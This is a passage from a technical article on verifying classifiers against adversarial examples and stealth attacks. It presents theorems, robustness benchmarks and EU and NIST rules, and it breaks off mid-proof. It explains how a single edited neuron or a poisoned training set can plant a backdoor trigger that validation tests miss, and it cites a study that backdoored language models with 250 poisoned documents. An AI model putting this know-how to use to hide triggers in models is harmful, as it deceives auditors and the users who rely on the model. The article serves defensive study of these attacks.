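# Verifying AI classifiers against small input changes and hidden model modifications

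## What it means for a classifier to be robust, resilient and verifiable

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as an image, one of a fixed set of labels. Classifiers read road signs for cars, sort spam from ordinary email, check faces against identity documents and look for tumours in medical scans. Many are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants (the weights) come from training on labelled examples. Nobody can tell from the weights what rule such a network follows, so its owner mostly judges it by testing it on examples with known answers.

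A classifier can pass that trial and still fail if someone alters the input or the network itself. Higham (2023), in *Can We Rely on AI?*, took a photograph that an 18-layer network correctly labelled a golden retriever and computed a change, too small for the eye to notice, that made the network label it "cabbage butterfly". An attacker can also alter the network so that it behaves as before on whatever the owner is likely to try but gives a wrong answer on an input the attacker has chosen. Tyukin, Higham and Gorban (2020), in *On Adversarial Examples and Stealth Attacks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, analysed both failures in one mathematical setting. They called the weakness to altered inputs "just one facet" of the larger topic of robust, resilient and verifiable performance. They did not define these three adjectives, each of which stands for a different kind of claim.

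### A classifier in two steps

A neural network classifier works in two steps. A *feature map* $\phi$ turns the input $u$ into a vector $x = \phi(u)$ of $n$ numbers, called features, and a *decision map* $F$ turns that vector into a label, usually by first computing a numerical score. The space of these vectors is called the feature space or latent space. In a large network, $n$ can be in the thousands, but the vectors may vary in far fewer directions, and the number of those directions is the intrinsic dimension.

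For example, a simple classifier might label a 2×2 image "vertical" or "horizontal" according to the direction of a stripe, where each pixel has a brightness between 0 and 1. The feature map computes $x_1$, the absolute difference between the average brightness of the left and right columns, and $x_2$, the same difference for the top and bottom rows. The decision map computes the score $x_1 - x_2$ and outputs "vertical" if it is positive and "horizontal" otherwise. If the top row has brightness 0.9 and 0.2 and the bottom row 0.7 and 0.2, the columns average 0.8 and 0.2, so $x_1 = 0.6$. The rows average 0.55 and 0.45, so $x_2 = 0.1$. The score is 0.5, so the label is "vertical".

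Tyukin and colleagues start from the feature vectors. Their $F$ maps points of the unit ball in $\mathbb{R}^n$ to a real number, and it can represent a few layers inside a network or the whole system from input to output. Their analysis does not depend on where the vectors came from. In their results, a "small" change therefore means a small distance between feature vectors, and whether a small change to the pixels can produce it depends on $\phi$.

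### Who can alter what

The *owner* runs the classifier and checks it on a *validation set*, a finite set of inputs that the attacker is assumed not to know. The *attacker* wants the classifier to give a wrong answer on some input. An outside *auditor* wants to establish whether the classifier is what its maker claims. Some auditors can only submit inputs and read the answers, some can inspect every weight, and a few also have a *reference model*, a trusted copy to compare with the deployed one.

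Attackers differ in what they control and what they know. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It distinguishes control of the test data, meaning the inputs that a deployed model receives, from control of the model's parameters. An attacker may also control training data or source code, or may only be able to send queries. The taxonomy calls an attack white-box if the attacker knows the system fully, black-box if the attacker knows little or nothing beyond the answers to queries, and gray-box if the attacker's knowledge is in between.

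Control of the inputs is enough for an *adversarial example*, an input altered slightly so that the classifier changes its answer. In the definition of Tyukin and colleagues, a point $x$ admits a $\delta$-adversarial example if there is a point $y$ with

$$\|x - y\| \le \delta \quad\text{and}\quad F(x) \ne F(y).$$

This definition does not refer to the correct label, whereas NIST's glossary refers to a modified sample that induces misclassification or misbehaviour. The two definitions can give different results when the original answer was wrong, since the altered input may then get the right one. In the four-pixel image, lowering the bottom-left pixel by 0.26 and raising the top-right pixel by 0.26 brings the score to −0.02 and changes the answer to "horizontal". Anyone would see a change that large, but far smaller ones change the answers of real classifiers.

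Control of the model allows a *stealth attack*. The attacker replaces $F$ by a modified map $F_a$ such that, for a validation set $\mathcal{V}$, a small tolerance $\varepsilon$, a chosen input $x'$ and a chosen shift $\Delta$,

$$|F(x) - F_a(x)| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for all } x \in \mathcal{V}, \qquad F_a(x') = F(x') + \Delta.$$

The input $x'$ is the *trigger*, which the owner does not know. The attacker knows nothing about $\mathcal{V}$ except an upper limit on its size. Tyukin and colleagues envisage the attacker as a disgruntled or corrupt member of a large development team who can change one or a few of the network's nodes. The broader term *backdoor* covers any hidden mechanism that makes a model give an attacker's chosen output on trigger inputs, whether it came from edited weights, poisoned training data or tampered code. A trigger can also be a pattern, such as a small patch,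 that works on any image to which the attacker adds it.

One extra rule can add a backdoor to the four-pixel classifier. The rule answers "horizontal" whenever the pixels, read row by row, are within 0.01 of 0.13, 0.88, 0.41 and 0.67 respectively. The original classifier answers "vertical" for these images. If the owner tests the modified program on 1,000 images with random pixels, the chance that any of them triggers the rule is about 1 in 6,000. Each additional pixel in the image would make that chance 50 times smaller.

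### Five claims

Let the function $f$ denote the whole classifier, from input to label. The usual terms of praise for a classifier, such as "robust", can then be stated as claims about $f$. These claims differ mainly in whether they cover most inputs, every input in some region, or every attack of some kind.

**Accuracy** means that a classifier $f$ labels most inputs correctly. If inputs $u$ with true labels $\ell$ come from a distribution $D$, then $f(u) = \ell$ with probability at least $1 - \eta$, for some small error rate $\eta$. A few wrong answers do not refute a claim of accuracy, and the claim does not guarantee a correct label for any particular input.

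**Local robustness** concerns every input near a given one. At an input $u_0$ and with radius $r$ the claim is

$$f(u) = f(u_0) \ \text{ for every } u \text{ with } \|u - u_0\| \le r.$$

A single exception, called an adversarial example, refutes the claim. Passing tests cannot prove it, because the region normally holds far too many inputs to try. A *certificate* can, because it is a proof that a stated property holds for every input in a stated region. For the striped image, we can write the certificate by hand. As long as the left column is brighter, the score equals the smaller of two differences, bottom-left minus top-right (here 0.5) and top-left minus bottom-right (here 0.7). If no pixel moves by more than $r$, each difference shrinks by at most $2r$, and so does the left column's lead of 0.6. All three stay positive for every $r$ below 0.25, so the label cannot change.

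The usefulness of such a certificate depends on how it measures distance. Vassilev and colleagues report a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without optimising anything, and a guarantee about tiny changes to each pixel would probably not have covered most of these edits.

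Robustness is also useless without accuracy. A classifier that answers "vertical" to everything is locally robust at every input and for every radius. It has no adversarial examples, and certifying it needs no calculation, but it is wrong on half of a balanced set of images. Any classifier that uses both labels, on inputs that vary continuously, has to switch from one to the other somewhere, and close to the switch it cannot be locally robust except at a tiny radius. It is therefore sensible to require that, for most inputs from the distribution, the label is right and stays right throughout a neighbourhood. How far a classifier can meet this requirement is disputed, and some theorems address the question. Higham cites a result that any way of training a network of fixed architecture must allow for examples of either inaccuracy or instability, where instability means extreme sensitivity of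 the output to the input.

From here on, **integrity** means that the model in service is the intended one. Strictly, this means that every weight is the same. A weaker version requires only that the two models give the same output, within a tolerance, on every input in a region. Proving this is called *equivalence verification*. To check either version, an auditor needs something to compare the model with. NIST uses the term "integrity violation" much more broadly, for any deliberate interference that makes the system produce the predictions an attacker wants. This includes adversarial examples, which leave the model unchanged.

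**Resilience** describes how a service performs over time. For every fault or attack in a stated class, a resilient service keeps its performance above a stated minimum during the disturbance and returns to a stated level within a stated period. The survey *Resilience and Resilient Systems of Artificial Intelligence* divides resilience into preparation, absorption of the disturbance, recovery and adaptation, and its measures include recovery time and loss of performance. It also includes graceful degradation, which means continuing at a lower level of performance instead of stopping. A service can be resilient even if nobody finds the cause of the disturbance. For example, a system in which two sound models outvote a compromised one can be resilient to the attack even if its owner never learns which model was compromised.

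**Verifiability** means that someone other than the maker can establish the other four properties with the access that person actually has. This requires a procedure that works on every model someone might submit, including one built to deceive. A *sound verifier* never declares a false property proved. A *complete verifier*, given enough time, always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. A verifier that never proves anything is sound but useless, so soundness needs to be reported with some measure of usefulness, much as robustness needs to be reported with accuracy.

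A claim about a classifier can be true even if an auditor cannot verify it. A backdoor is *black-box undetectable* if no efficient test can tell the model from a clean one by queries alone, and *white-box undetectable* if no efficient test can do so even with the full weights. Even without undetectable backdoors, Vassilev and colleagues warn that people may be unable to audit a model's weights for vulnerabilities as they often can with open-source software.

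### What the two attacks have in common, and where they part

Tyukin and colleagues trace both weaknesses to the high dimension of the feature space. Adversarial examples become likely in such a space when the data are not too concentrated. High dimension also means that a change to a single neuron can go undetected when the owner tests the model on a secret validation set, unless that set is exponentially large. In both cases, the owner has checked only a tiny fraction of the points the space can hold.

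Adversarial examples exist in honestly built models, so the attacker only has to find one by making small changes to a genuine input. The attacker may have to search again for each new target input. A stealth attack instead requires access to the model, perhaps only once. Afterwards, the trigger works whenever the attacker presents it, and it need not resemble anything the classifier normally receives.

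An owner who worries about both small input changes and hidden model modifications has to establish local robustness and integrity separately. The backdoor in the four-pixel classifier acts only when the top-left pixel is near 0.13, whereas the certificate for the striped image covers top-left values above 0.65. The certificate therefore remains valid for the modified program, and an auditor who rechecked it would find nothing wrong. Conversely, a proof that a deployed model matches its reference model does not establish robustness, because the deployed model then shares all of the reference model's adversarial examples.

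### What the law and the standards ask for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (full text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page) names adversarial examples and model poisoning, but not stealth attacks. It applies to "high-risk" systems, a legal category for uses with serious consequences for people's safety or rights. These systems must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the article suggests redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. They must also be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, technical measures must prevent, detect and respond to attacks such as data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples.

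The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act treats robustness mainly as a matter of faults and errors and puts adversarial examples under cybersecurity, whereas *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) follows the machine-learning practice of dividing robustness into adversarial and non-adversarial kinds. The article's wording fits stealth attacks even less well. It describes model poisoning as manipulation of "pre-trained components used in training", and its general duty concerns unauthorised third parties. Neither description fits a developer with legitimate access who edits one neuron of a finished model well, though the article also mentions "model flaws",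 which may be broad enough to cover the result. The European Commission's study of the draft law, *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, interprets the cybersecurity requirement as applying to the whole AI system, of which the model is one component.

NIST's taxonomy is voluntary. It defines model poisoning more broadly, as poisoning through control of the model, and covers suppliers who add malicious code. It defines a trojan, a term largely interchangeable with backdoor, as a malicious modification that is hard to detect and changes the system's function on a signal from the attacker, which is close to the stealth attack. Under this definition, the trigger must also be rare in normal operation, or users would become suspicious. NIST issued a corrected file of the taxonomy (Vassilev and colleagues) in April 2025, flagged another error that June, and intends to revise the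 taxonomy as attacks and defences develop. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a series on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029, with an overview published in 2021 and a part on formal methods, which use mathematical proof, published in 2023.

Article 15 lists kinds of attack, but it sets no radius within which a label must hold and no maximum error rate. It requires providers to declare accuracy figures, but not robustness figures, in the instructions for use, and it leaves measurement to benchmarks that the Commission is to encourage. Higham objected to this kind of drafting while the Act was still a proposal. He argued that goals such as robustness are, in a well-defined sense, mathematically unachievable, and that regulators must therefore define their terms and acknowledge the known limits. The word "appropriate" leaves room for those limits, but a provider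 and an auditor could disagree about whether a given classifier complies and be unable to settle the matter from the article's text.

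## Why small changes to an input can change the answer

Higham's view that lawmakers are asking for something mathematically impossible is based partly on theorems showing that adversarial examples are inevitable under certain assumptions. Several of these theorems rely on the fact that almost all of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. If the inputs of one class fill such a ball in the feature space, and points just outside it have other labels, then nearly every input of that class is close to a point with a different label.

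### Most of a ball lies near its surface

The volume of an $n$-dimensional ball is proportional to the $n$-th power of its radius. Shrinking the radius from $r$ to $r - \varepsilon$ leaves a fraction $(1 - \varepsilon/r)^n$ of the volume, so the outer shell of thickness $\varepsilon$ holds the fraction

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{r}\right)^n.$$

Suppose a ball's outer shell is 1% as thick as the ball's radius. The shell holds about 3% of the volume in three dimensions, 10% in 10 dimensions, 63% in 100, and 99% in 500, because each extra dimension multiplies the core's share of the volume by 0.99.

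### The theorem of 2020

Tyukin and colleagues applied this property to classifiers. They assume that feature vectors and their true labels come from some unknown probability distribution. Let $P(A)$ be the probability that a random input belongs to class $A$, and let $p_A$ be the probability density of the feature vectors in that class. Their theorem needs a ball of radius $r$ in the feature space that meets three conditions:

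- **Location.** The ball contains a set $\mathcal{C}_A$ of feature vectors.
- **Labels.** The classifier gives the label $A$ to every point of $\mathcal{C}_A$. From any point on the surface of the ball, a step of length at most $\Delta$ leads to some point with a different label.
- **Density.** Nowhere in the ball is $p_A$ more than $C$ times the density of a uniform distribution over the ball. A random member of class $A$ falls in $\mathcal{C}_A$ with probability at least $\nu$.

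In the simplest case, $\nu = C = 1$, the class is spread evenly over the whole ball and the classifier labels all of it correctly. A larger $C$ allows the data to form denser clumps.

The theorem then states that for any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and $r$, a random input has an adversarial example within distance $\varepsilon + \Delta$ with probability at least

$$P(A)\,\max\left\{\nu - C\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{r}\right)^n,\ 0\right\}.$$

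The proof takes four steps.

1. Consider the core of the ball, with the same centre and radius $r - \varepsilon$. Its volume is $(1 - \varepsilon/r)^n$ times that of the whole ball, and the density is at most $C$ times uniform. A random member of class $A$ therefore lies in the core with probability at most $C(1 - \varepsilon/r)^n$.
2. A random member of class $A$ lies in $\mathcal{C}_A$ with probability at least $\nu$. Subtracting the core, it lies in $\mathcal{C}_A$ and in the outer shell with probability at least $\nu - C(1 - \varepsilon/r)^n$.
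3. From a point in the shell, a move of at most $\varepsilon$ straight outwards reaches the surface, and a further step of at most $\Delta$ reaches a point with another label. The two moves together cover a distance of at most $\varepsilon + \Delta$. The classifier labels the starting point $A$ and the end point something else, so the end point is an adversarial example.
4. Multiplying by $P(A)$ gives the probability for a random input of any class.

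The published proof differs slightly in the second step, where it counts every member of class $A$ in the shell, including points outside $\mathcal{C}_A$ that the classifier might not label $A$. Counting only the points of $\mathcal{C}_A$ closes this gap and leaves the bound unchanged.

With $\nu = C = 1$ and $\varepsilon/r = 0.01$, the factor that multiplies $P(A)$ is the shell's share of the volume, which rises from about 0.10 at $n = 10$ to 0.99 at $n = 500$. At $n = 500$, if a classifier has ten equally common classes and only one of them meets the conditions, the theorem guarantees adversarial examples for about 9.9% of all inputs, or about 99% if all ten meet them.

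Moderate clumping only delays the effect. For $C = 10$ and $\nu = 0.9$, the bound is zero until $n$ reaches 240 and then climbs towards $0.9\,P(A)$. Since $(1 - \varepsilon/r)^n$ is smaller than $e^{-n\varepsilon/r}$, with ten times as many dimensions about the same guarantee holds for an $\varepsilon$ one tenth as large.

### How near is the other class?

The geometry accounts only for $\varepsilon$. The distance $\Delta$ from the surface of the ball to another label is an assumption, and the conclusion weakens as $\Delta$ grows. Suppose a class fills a ball of radius 0.5, but the classifier extends its label out to a radius of 0.8. Then $\Delta$ is 0.3. In 500 dimensions, the theorem guarantees that 99% of the class can reach another label by moving 0.305, but that is more than half the radius of the ball, which is too large to call a small change.

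*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) objects to concentration arguments in general because the natural examples of a class may be a tiny fraction of all the inputs that receive its label. If those examples are far from any boundary, the concentration of volume does not explain why small changes to them change the classifier's answer.

Tyukin and colleagues conclude that a robust system needs either concentrated data or a low dimension. Their theorem also allows a third possibility, a wide region around the data where the label stays the same. Finding out whether real classifiers have such a region requires measurement.

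Measurements so far suggest that an ordinary classifier's decision boundary runs close to most of the data. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) attacked networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, so opposite corners of the space of possible images are about 55 apart. For test images that were successfully attacked, the smallest change that worked had an average length between 0.35 and 1.47, depending on which two classes the network had to tell apart. These are distances between images, not between feature vectors.

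### The isoperimetric argument

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, showed how to prove that another label is near without assuming it. In their simplest case, the inputs lie on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions. Every class, except perhaps one, has a label that covers at most half of the sphere. For each of these classes, the other labels together cover at least half.

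We can enlarge the region with the other labels by adding every point within distance $\varepsilon$ of it, measured along the surface. An isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about the least boundary a region of given size can have, implies that the enlarged region is at least as big as a half-sphere enlarged in the same way. In high dimensions, such a half-sphere covers almost the whole sphere. The points that have the class's label and are more than $\varepsilon$ from any other label therefore occupy at most a fraction $\sqrt{\pi/8}\; e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2}$ of the sphere.

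If the density of the class is never more than $V$ times uniform, a random member of it either gets a wrong label or has an adversarial example within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least

$$1 - V\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\; e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

For $V = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is 62% at $n = 101$ and 99.6% at $n = 1001$. The bound holds for every classifier, so no training method can avoid it.

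Shafahi and colleagues make a stronger assumption about the data. They compare its density with a uniform distribution over the entire space, while Tyukin and colleagues limit the density only inside one ball, which may be small. A density of 1,000 times uniform weakens the Shafahi result only slightly, since at $n = 1001$ a slightly larger $\varepsilon$ of 0.15 still gives 99%. But if this multiple, $V$, grows exponentially with $n$, the guarantee can disappear.

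They also treat images whose pixels lie between 0 and 1, which fill a cube instead of a sphere. The guarantee that adversarial examples exist is strong for Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes), because typical distances in the cube grow with $\sqrt{n}$ while the necessary $\varepsilon$ does not. The guarantee is weak for the max norm, which limits the largest change to any single pixel value. At the usual experimental limit of 8/255, their basic formula for the cube gives a negative probability, which is uninformative, even for uniform data. A tighter version helps when a class has a small share of the cube. If the class fills one thousandth of the cube evenly, at least 23% of its members have an adversarial example within 8/255.

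### Why random noise rarely finds these examples

Sutton and colleagues found that an owner who adds random noise to test images and checks whether the label changes will mostly fail to discover adversarial examples. Tyukin and colleagues, all three of whom belong to that group, had left the effect of noise to later work.

Suppose an input lies at distance $\varepsilon$ from a flat boundary, and a tester adds noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius $\delta \geq \varepsilon$. The noise crosses the boundary with probability at most

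$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}.$$

Only the part of the noise that points directly towards or away from the boundary changes the input's distance to it. A random vector of length $\delta$ is spread over $n$ perpendicular directions, so it moves the input only about $\delta/\sqrt{n}$ towards the boundary or away from it. For a CIFAR-10 image, $\sqrt{n}$ is about 55. Noise ten times as long as the shortest adversarial change therefore typically covers less than a fifth of the distance to the boundary, and the formula puts the chance of crossing at about one in ten million. An attacker can instead choose the direction of the change. The gradient of the network's error, which anyone with the weights can compute, gives the direction that raises the error fastest, and a step that way often crosses the boundary.

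Sutton and colleagues built a model in which high accuracy, adversarial examples and resistance to noise occur together. Each of two classes occupies a ball of radius 1, and the centres are $2\varepsilon$ apart, so the balls overlap heavily when $\varepsilon$ is small. The classifier's boundary is the plane halfway between the centres. In high dimensions, almost every point of a ball lies close to any given plane through the ball's centre, so nearly all the data lie on the correct side of the boundary, about $\varepsilon$ from it.

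For evenly spread data with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the theorems in their paper imply that the classifier gets fewer than two inputs in a million wrong. A change of length 0.1 can produce a wrong answer for all but two inputs in a million, but random noise of length up to 0.1 does so with a probability of at most about 3 in 100,000. The paper also proves that a change which pushes one input well past the boundary will probably do the same to other inputs of that class. This may help explain why attackers can sometimes use one pattern on many images.

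To test the idea on real images, Sutton and colleagues trained a separate network for each pair of classes in CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and a set of German traffic signs. They also used two ready-made networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each image on which an attack succeeded, they drew 2,000 random perturbations up to 5 or 10 times as long as the attack (only 10 times for ImageNet). The table gives results for test images, with medians over pairs of neighbouring classes for the first three collections.

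| Images | Correctly labelled images that an attack could change | Of these, changed by noise up to 5 times as long | Changed by noise up to 10 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.0% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| Traffic signs | 77.0% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet (ResNet50 network) | 94.2% | not measured | 2.5% |
| ImageNet (VGG19 network) | 97.1% | not measured | 1.4% |

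An image counts as changed by noise if even one of the 2,000 attempts succeeded, so noise is a poor way to look for adversarial examples. It is still far more effective than the formula for a flat boundary suggests. For CIFAR-10 and noise ten times as long, the formula implies that at most about one image in 5,000 should change, but 40.6% did. The formula ignores the curvature of real boundaries. The attack also searched along a single direction, so the true distance to the boundary may have been shorter than the length it found. The flat model explains why noise does so much worse than an attack, but it does not accurately predict the size of the difference.

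The effect also depends on a gap between the data and the boundary. When Sutton and colleagues replaced the two balls with two half-balls whose flat faces touch, the chance that noise changes a label no longer vanished as $n$ grew. So a small margin around typical inputs, which looks like a sign of stability, keeps random testing from finding the adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, adding noise during training left the networks about as easy to attack and greatly reduced their accuracy.

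### How many dimensions real data have

The dimension in these theorems is the number of coordinates, which may be much larger than the intrinsic dimension of real data. Higham suggests estimating the intrinsic dimension of the inputs and of the data as it passes through the network's layers, and reducing it where necessary so that the theorems' assumptions no longer hold.

If the feature vectors of a class lie on a flat surface of $d$ dimensions inside the larger space, they have no finite density in the larger space, so no constant $C$ exists and the 2020 theorem gives no guarantee. The same proof works within the surface, with $d$ in place of $n$. For evenly spread data, $\varepsilon$ must be 37% of the radius for the shell to hold 99% of the class when $d = 10$, compared with less than 1% when $n = 500$.

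A low intrinsic dimension removes one proof that a classifier is vulnerable, but it does not make the classifier robust. An attacker can still move an input off the surface that holds the data, where training has done little to constrain the network's output. The feature map can also be steep, so a tiny change to the pixels moves the feature vector a long way.

Shafahi and colleagues tested how the number of pixels affects vulnerability, using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits of 28×28 pixels. They enlarged each image by replacing every pixel with a square block of identical pixels, which adds coordinates but no new information. They proved that the change needed to defeat every possible classifier grows in proportion to the width of the image, as does the Euclidean length of the image, so the larger images are no harder to defend. Networks with ordinary training were still much easier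 to attack on the larger images. Networks trained to resist attacks were not, and the change needed to defeat them doubled each time the width doubled. The extra weakness of the ordinary networks evidently came from their training and not from the data.

Shafahi and colleagues then compared digits enlarged to 56×56 pixels with CIFAR-10. The two datasets have almost the same number of coordinates (3,136 and 3,072) and the same number of classes, but the CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to attack, with or without special training. Neighbouring pixels in the digits are nearly always alike, so those images occupy a small, dense part of the space, whereas photographs are more varied. They concluded that the complexity of the images matters more than their dimension. This agrees with the 2020 theorem, since $C$ may itself rise steeply with $n$.

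They also considered letting a classifier answer "don't know" outside the regions where it has seen data. The theorems would not apply to such a classifier, because they assume a label for every input. But an attacker could still make it useless by pushing inputs into the "don't know" region.

### What adversarial training achieves

The most widely studied defence is *adversarial training*, in which the network learns from attacked images. If $L$ measures the error of a network with weights $\theta$ on an input $u$ with true label $\ell$, the aim is

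$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(u,\ell)}\left[\max_{\|d\| \le r} L(\theta;\, u + d,\, \ell)\right].$$

For each training image, the program looks for the change $d$ within the permitted size $r$ that raises the error most, usually by taking several steps along the gradient. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed image. An early version of this training took only one step along the gradient, and Shafahi and colleagues write that attacks with several steps soon defeated the resulting networks.

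Researchers usually report a network's *clean accuracy*, the share of unaltered test images it labels correctly, and its *robust accuracy*, the share it still labels correctly under attack. The standard attack, AutoAttack, combines four methods. A stronger attack might succeed where AutoAttack fails, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value, and only certificates can supply a lower limit.

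*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects the results of 186 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, and reached similar accuracy. The table shows clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy, with the difference in percentage points in brackets. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

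| Images | Largest permitted change | Most robust network in RobustBench | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel value | 93.60%, 75.28% (18.3) | 95.76%, 74.97% (20.8) |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean length 0.5 | 95.51%, 87.28% (8.2) | 97.00%, 86.06% (10.9) |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per pixel value | 75.13%, 44.78% (30.4) | 82.45%, 44.07% (38.4) |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per pixel value | 78.80%, 62.12% (16.7) | not reported |

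A limit of 8/255 lets an attacker change each value by about 3% of the brightness range. On CIFAR-10, such a change can have a Euclidean length of up to 1.74, more than three times the limit in the second row. This helps explain why the results in that row are better. Although Bunzel published the comparison in July 2026, the newest network in RobustBench dates from 2024, so the ranking may not reflect more recent progress.

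Robust networks also lose accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel compared them with the best ordinarily trained networks, which reach 99.50% on CIFAR-10, 96.08% on CIFAR-100 and 91.00% on ImageNet. The most robust networks under the limits per pixel value score about 6, 21 and 12 points lower, respectively. Part of this gap comes from differences in design. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, the robust networks as a whole lost an average of 7.6, 17.5 and 8.5 points. For about half of the 186 networks, Bunzel used a related design because nobody had published a result for an ordinarily trained network of the exact design.

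It is unclear how much of this loss is unavoidable. Wu and colleagues trained a smaller transformer on CIFAR-10 with different mixtures of real images and images from a generative model. With real images alone, it reached 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% robust accuracy against a simpler attack than AutoAttack. With 90% generated images, it reached 94.4% and 73.8%. More data improved both figures, so a shortage of training data, and not only geometry, had limited them. The best result needed a larger network and 10,000 passes through the training data.

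Robust accuracy also depends heavily on how much the input is allowed to change. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports AutoAttack results for a small, adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. The network's robust accuracy was 46.95% when each pixel value could change by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255, which is about an eighth of the range.

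## How a change to one neuron can stay hidden from tests

Robust accuracy describes the network as its owner trained it. An attacker who can change the network can create a weak point by altering one neuron, instead of searching for one that already exists. In 2020, Tyukin and colleagues worked out conditions under which the owner's tests will almost certainly miss such a change.

### Poisoned data and edited models

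An attacker can introduce a hidden modification through the training data. The attacker adds examples that carry a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, and labels them with the wrong answer. The network learns to give that answer whenever the trigger appears and learns everything else much as usual. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) was an early demonstration that a third party hired to train a network can plant a backdoor this way.

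The attacker may need very few poisoned examples. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The number hardly depended on model size, even though the largest model learned from over 20 times as much text as the smallest. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish after a certain phrase, so more complicated behaviour might take more documents.

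The attacker can also edit a finished model directly, without retraining it. *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks* (Tyukin, Higham and colleagues, 2021) lists people who might have the opportunity, including members of the development team, IT staff where the system runs, a cloud provider, and anyone who passes on copies of a model through a public repository.

Someone who poisons data usually accepts a slight change in validation performance, as long as it stays within what the user expects. A stealth attack, which edits the network directly, can leave every validation output exactly as it was. It also works on fully trusted hardware and software, because the malicious step is part of the network's ordinary arithmetic. By contrast, in an earlier attack that Tyukin and colleagues describe, a service provider hides instructions in the least significant bits of the weights,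 and the provider's own software has to extract them when the trigger arrives.

### The formal definition

The 2020 definition lets a stealth attack move the score by at most $\varepsilon$ on validation inputs and requires a shift of exactly $\Delta$ at the trigger, which it treats as a feature vector. The 2021 definition keeps the first condition but requires an actual input $u'$, such as an image, at which the score shifts by at least $\Delta$:

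$$|F(\phi(u')) - F_a(\phi(u'))| \ge \Delta.$$

It also allows $\varepsilon = 0$, in which case the score stays exactly the same on the validation set. In a classifier with several labels, $F$ is the score of the label the attacker wants to influence. In practice, the attacker chooses $\Delta$ large enough to change the trigger's label.

The theorems concern an attacker who does not know the validation set and may change only one neuron. An attacker who knew the set and could change much of the network could easily retrain it to reproduce all the old answers and one new one, because a network with more adjustable weights than inputs to fit can usually match any set of answers.

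### One unit that is nearly always silent

A neuron, or unit, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, subtracts a threshold and passes the outcome through a simple function. The commonest function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers by zero. Tyukin and colleagues add to the original score the output of one such unit,

$$A(x) = D \max\left\{\kappa\left(\langle x, x'\rangle - \frac{1+\gamma}{2}\|x'\|^2\right),\ 0\right\}.$$

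Here $x'$ is the trigger's feature vector, and $\langle x, x'\rangle$ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The positive numbers $\kappa$ and $D$ set the unit's strength, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, sets its threshold.

The inner product measures how far $x$ extends in the direction of $x'$. The points where it equals the threshold form a plane that divides the feature space in two. On the side below the threshold, the unit outputs exactly zero, so the modified classifier gives the same score as the original. The trigger is on the other side, because $\langle x', x'\rangle = \|x'\|^2$, which is above the threshold. The attack therefore succeeds, with $\varepsilon = 0$, if the feature vectors of all validation inputs are on the side where the unit outputs zero.

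The theorem's condition is slightly stronger. Every validation vector $x_i$ must satisfy $\langle x_i, x'\rangle < \gamma\|x'\|^2$, which leaves a gap between the validation data and the threshold. A ReLU does not need this gap, but some networks use a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function that is never exactly zero. A sigmoid unit needs the gap so that its output can fall from at least $\Delta$ at the trigger to at most $\varepsilon$ on the validation set.

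### Why a random trigger avoids the validation set

Suppose that the validation set has at most $M$ inputs, that their feature vectors all lie in the unit ball in $n$ dimensions, and that the attacker draws $x'$ uniformly at random from the same ball. The 2020 theorem states that the attack succeeds with probability at least

$$1 - M\left(\frac{1}{2\gamma}\right)^n.$$

We can derive this bound by counting the triggers that would fail.

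1. A validation vector $x_i$ can spoil the attack only if $\langle x_i, x'\rangle \ge \gamma\|x'\|^2$.
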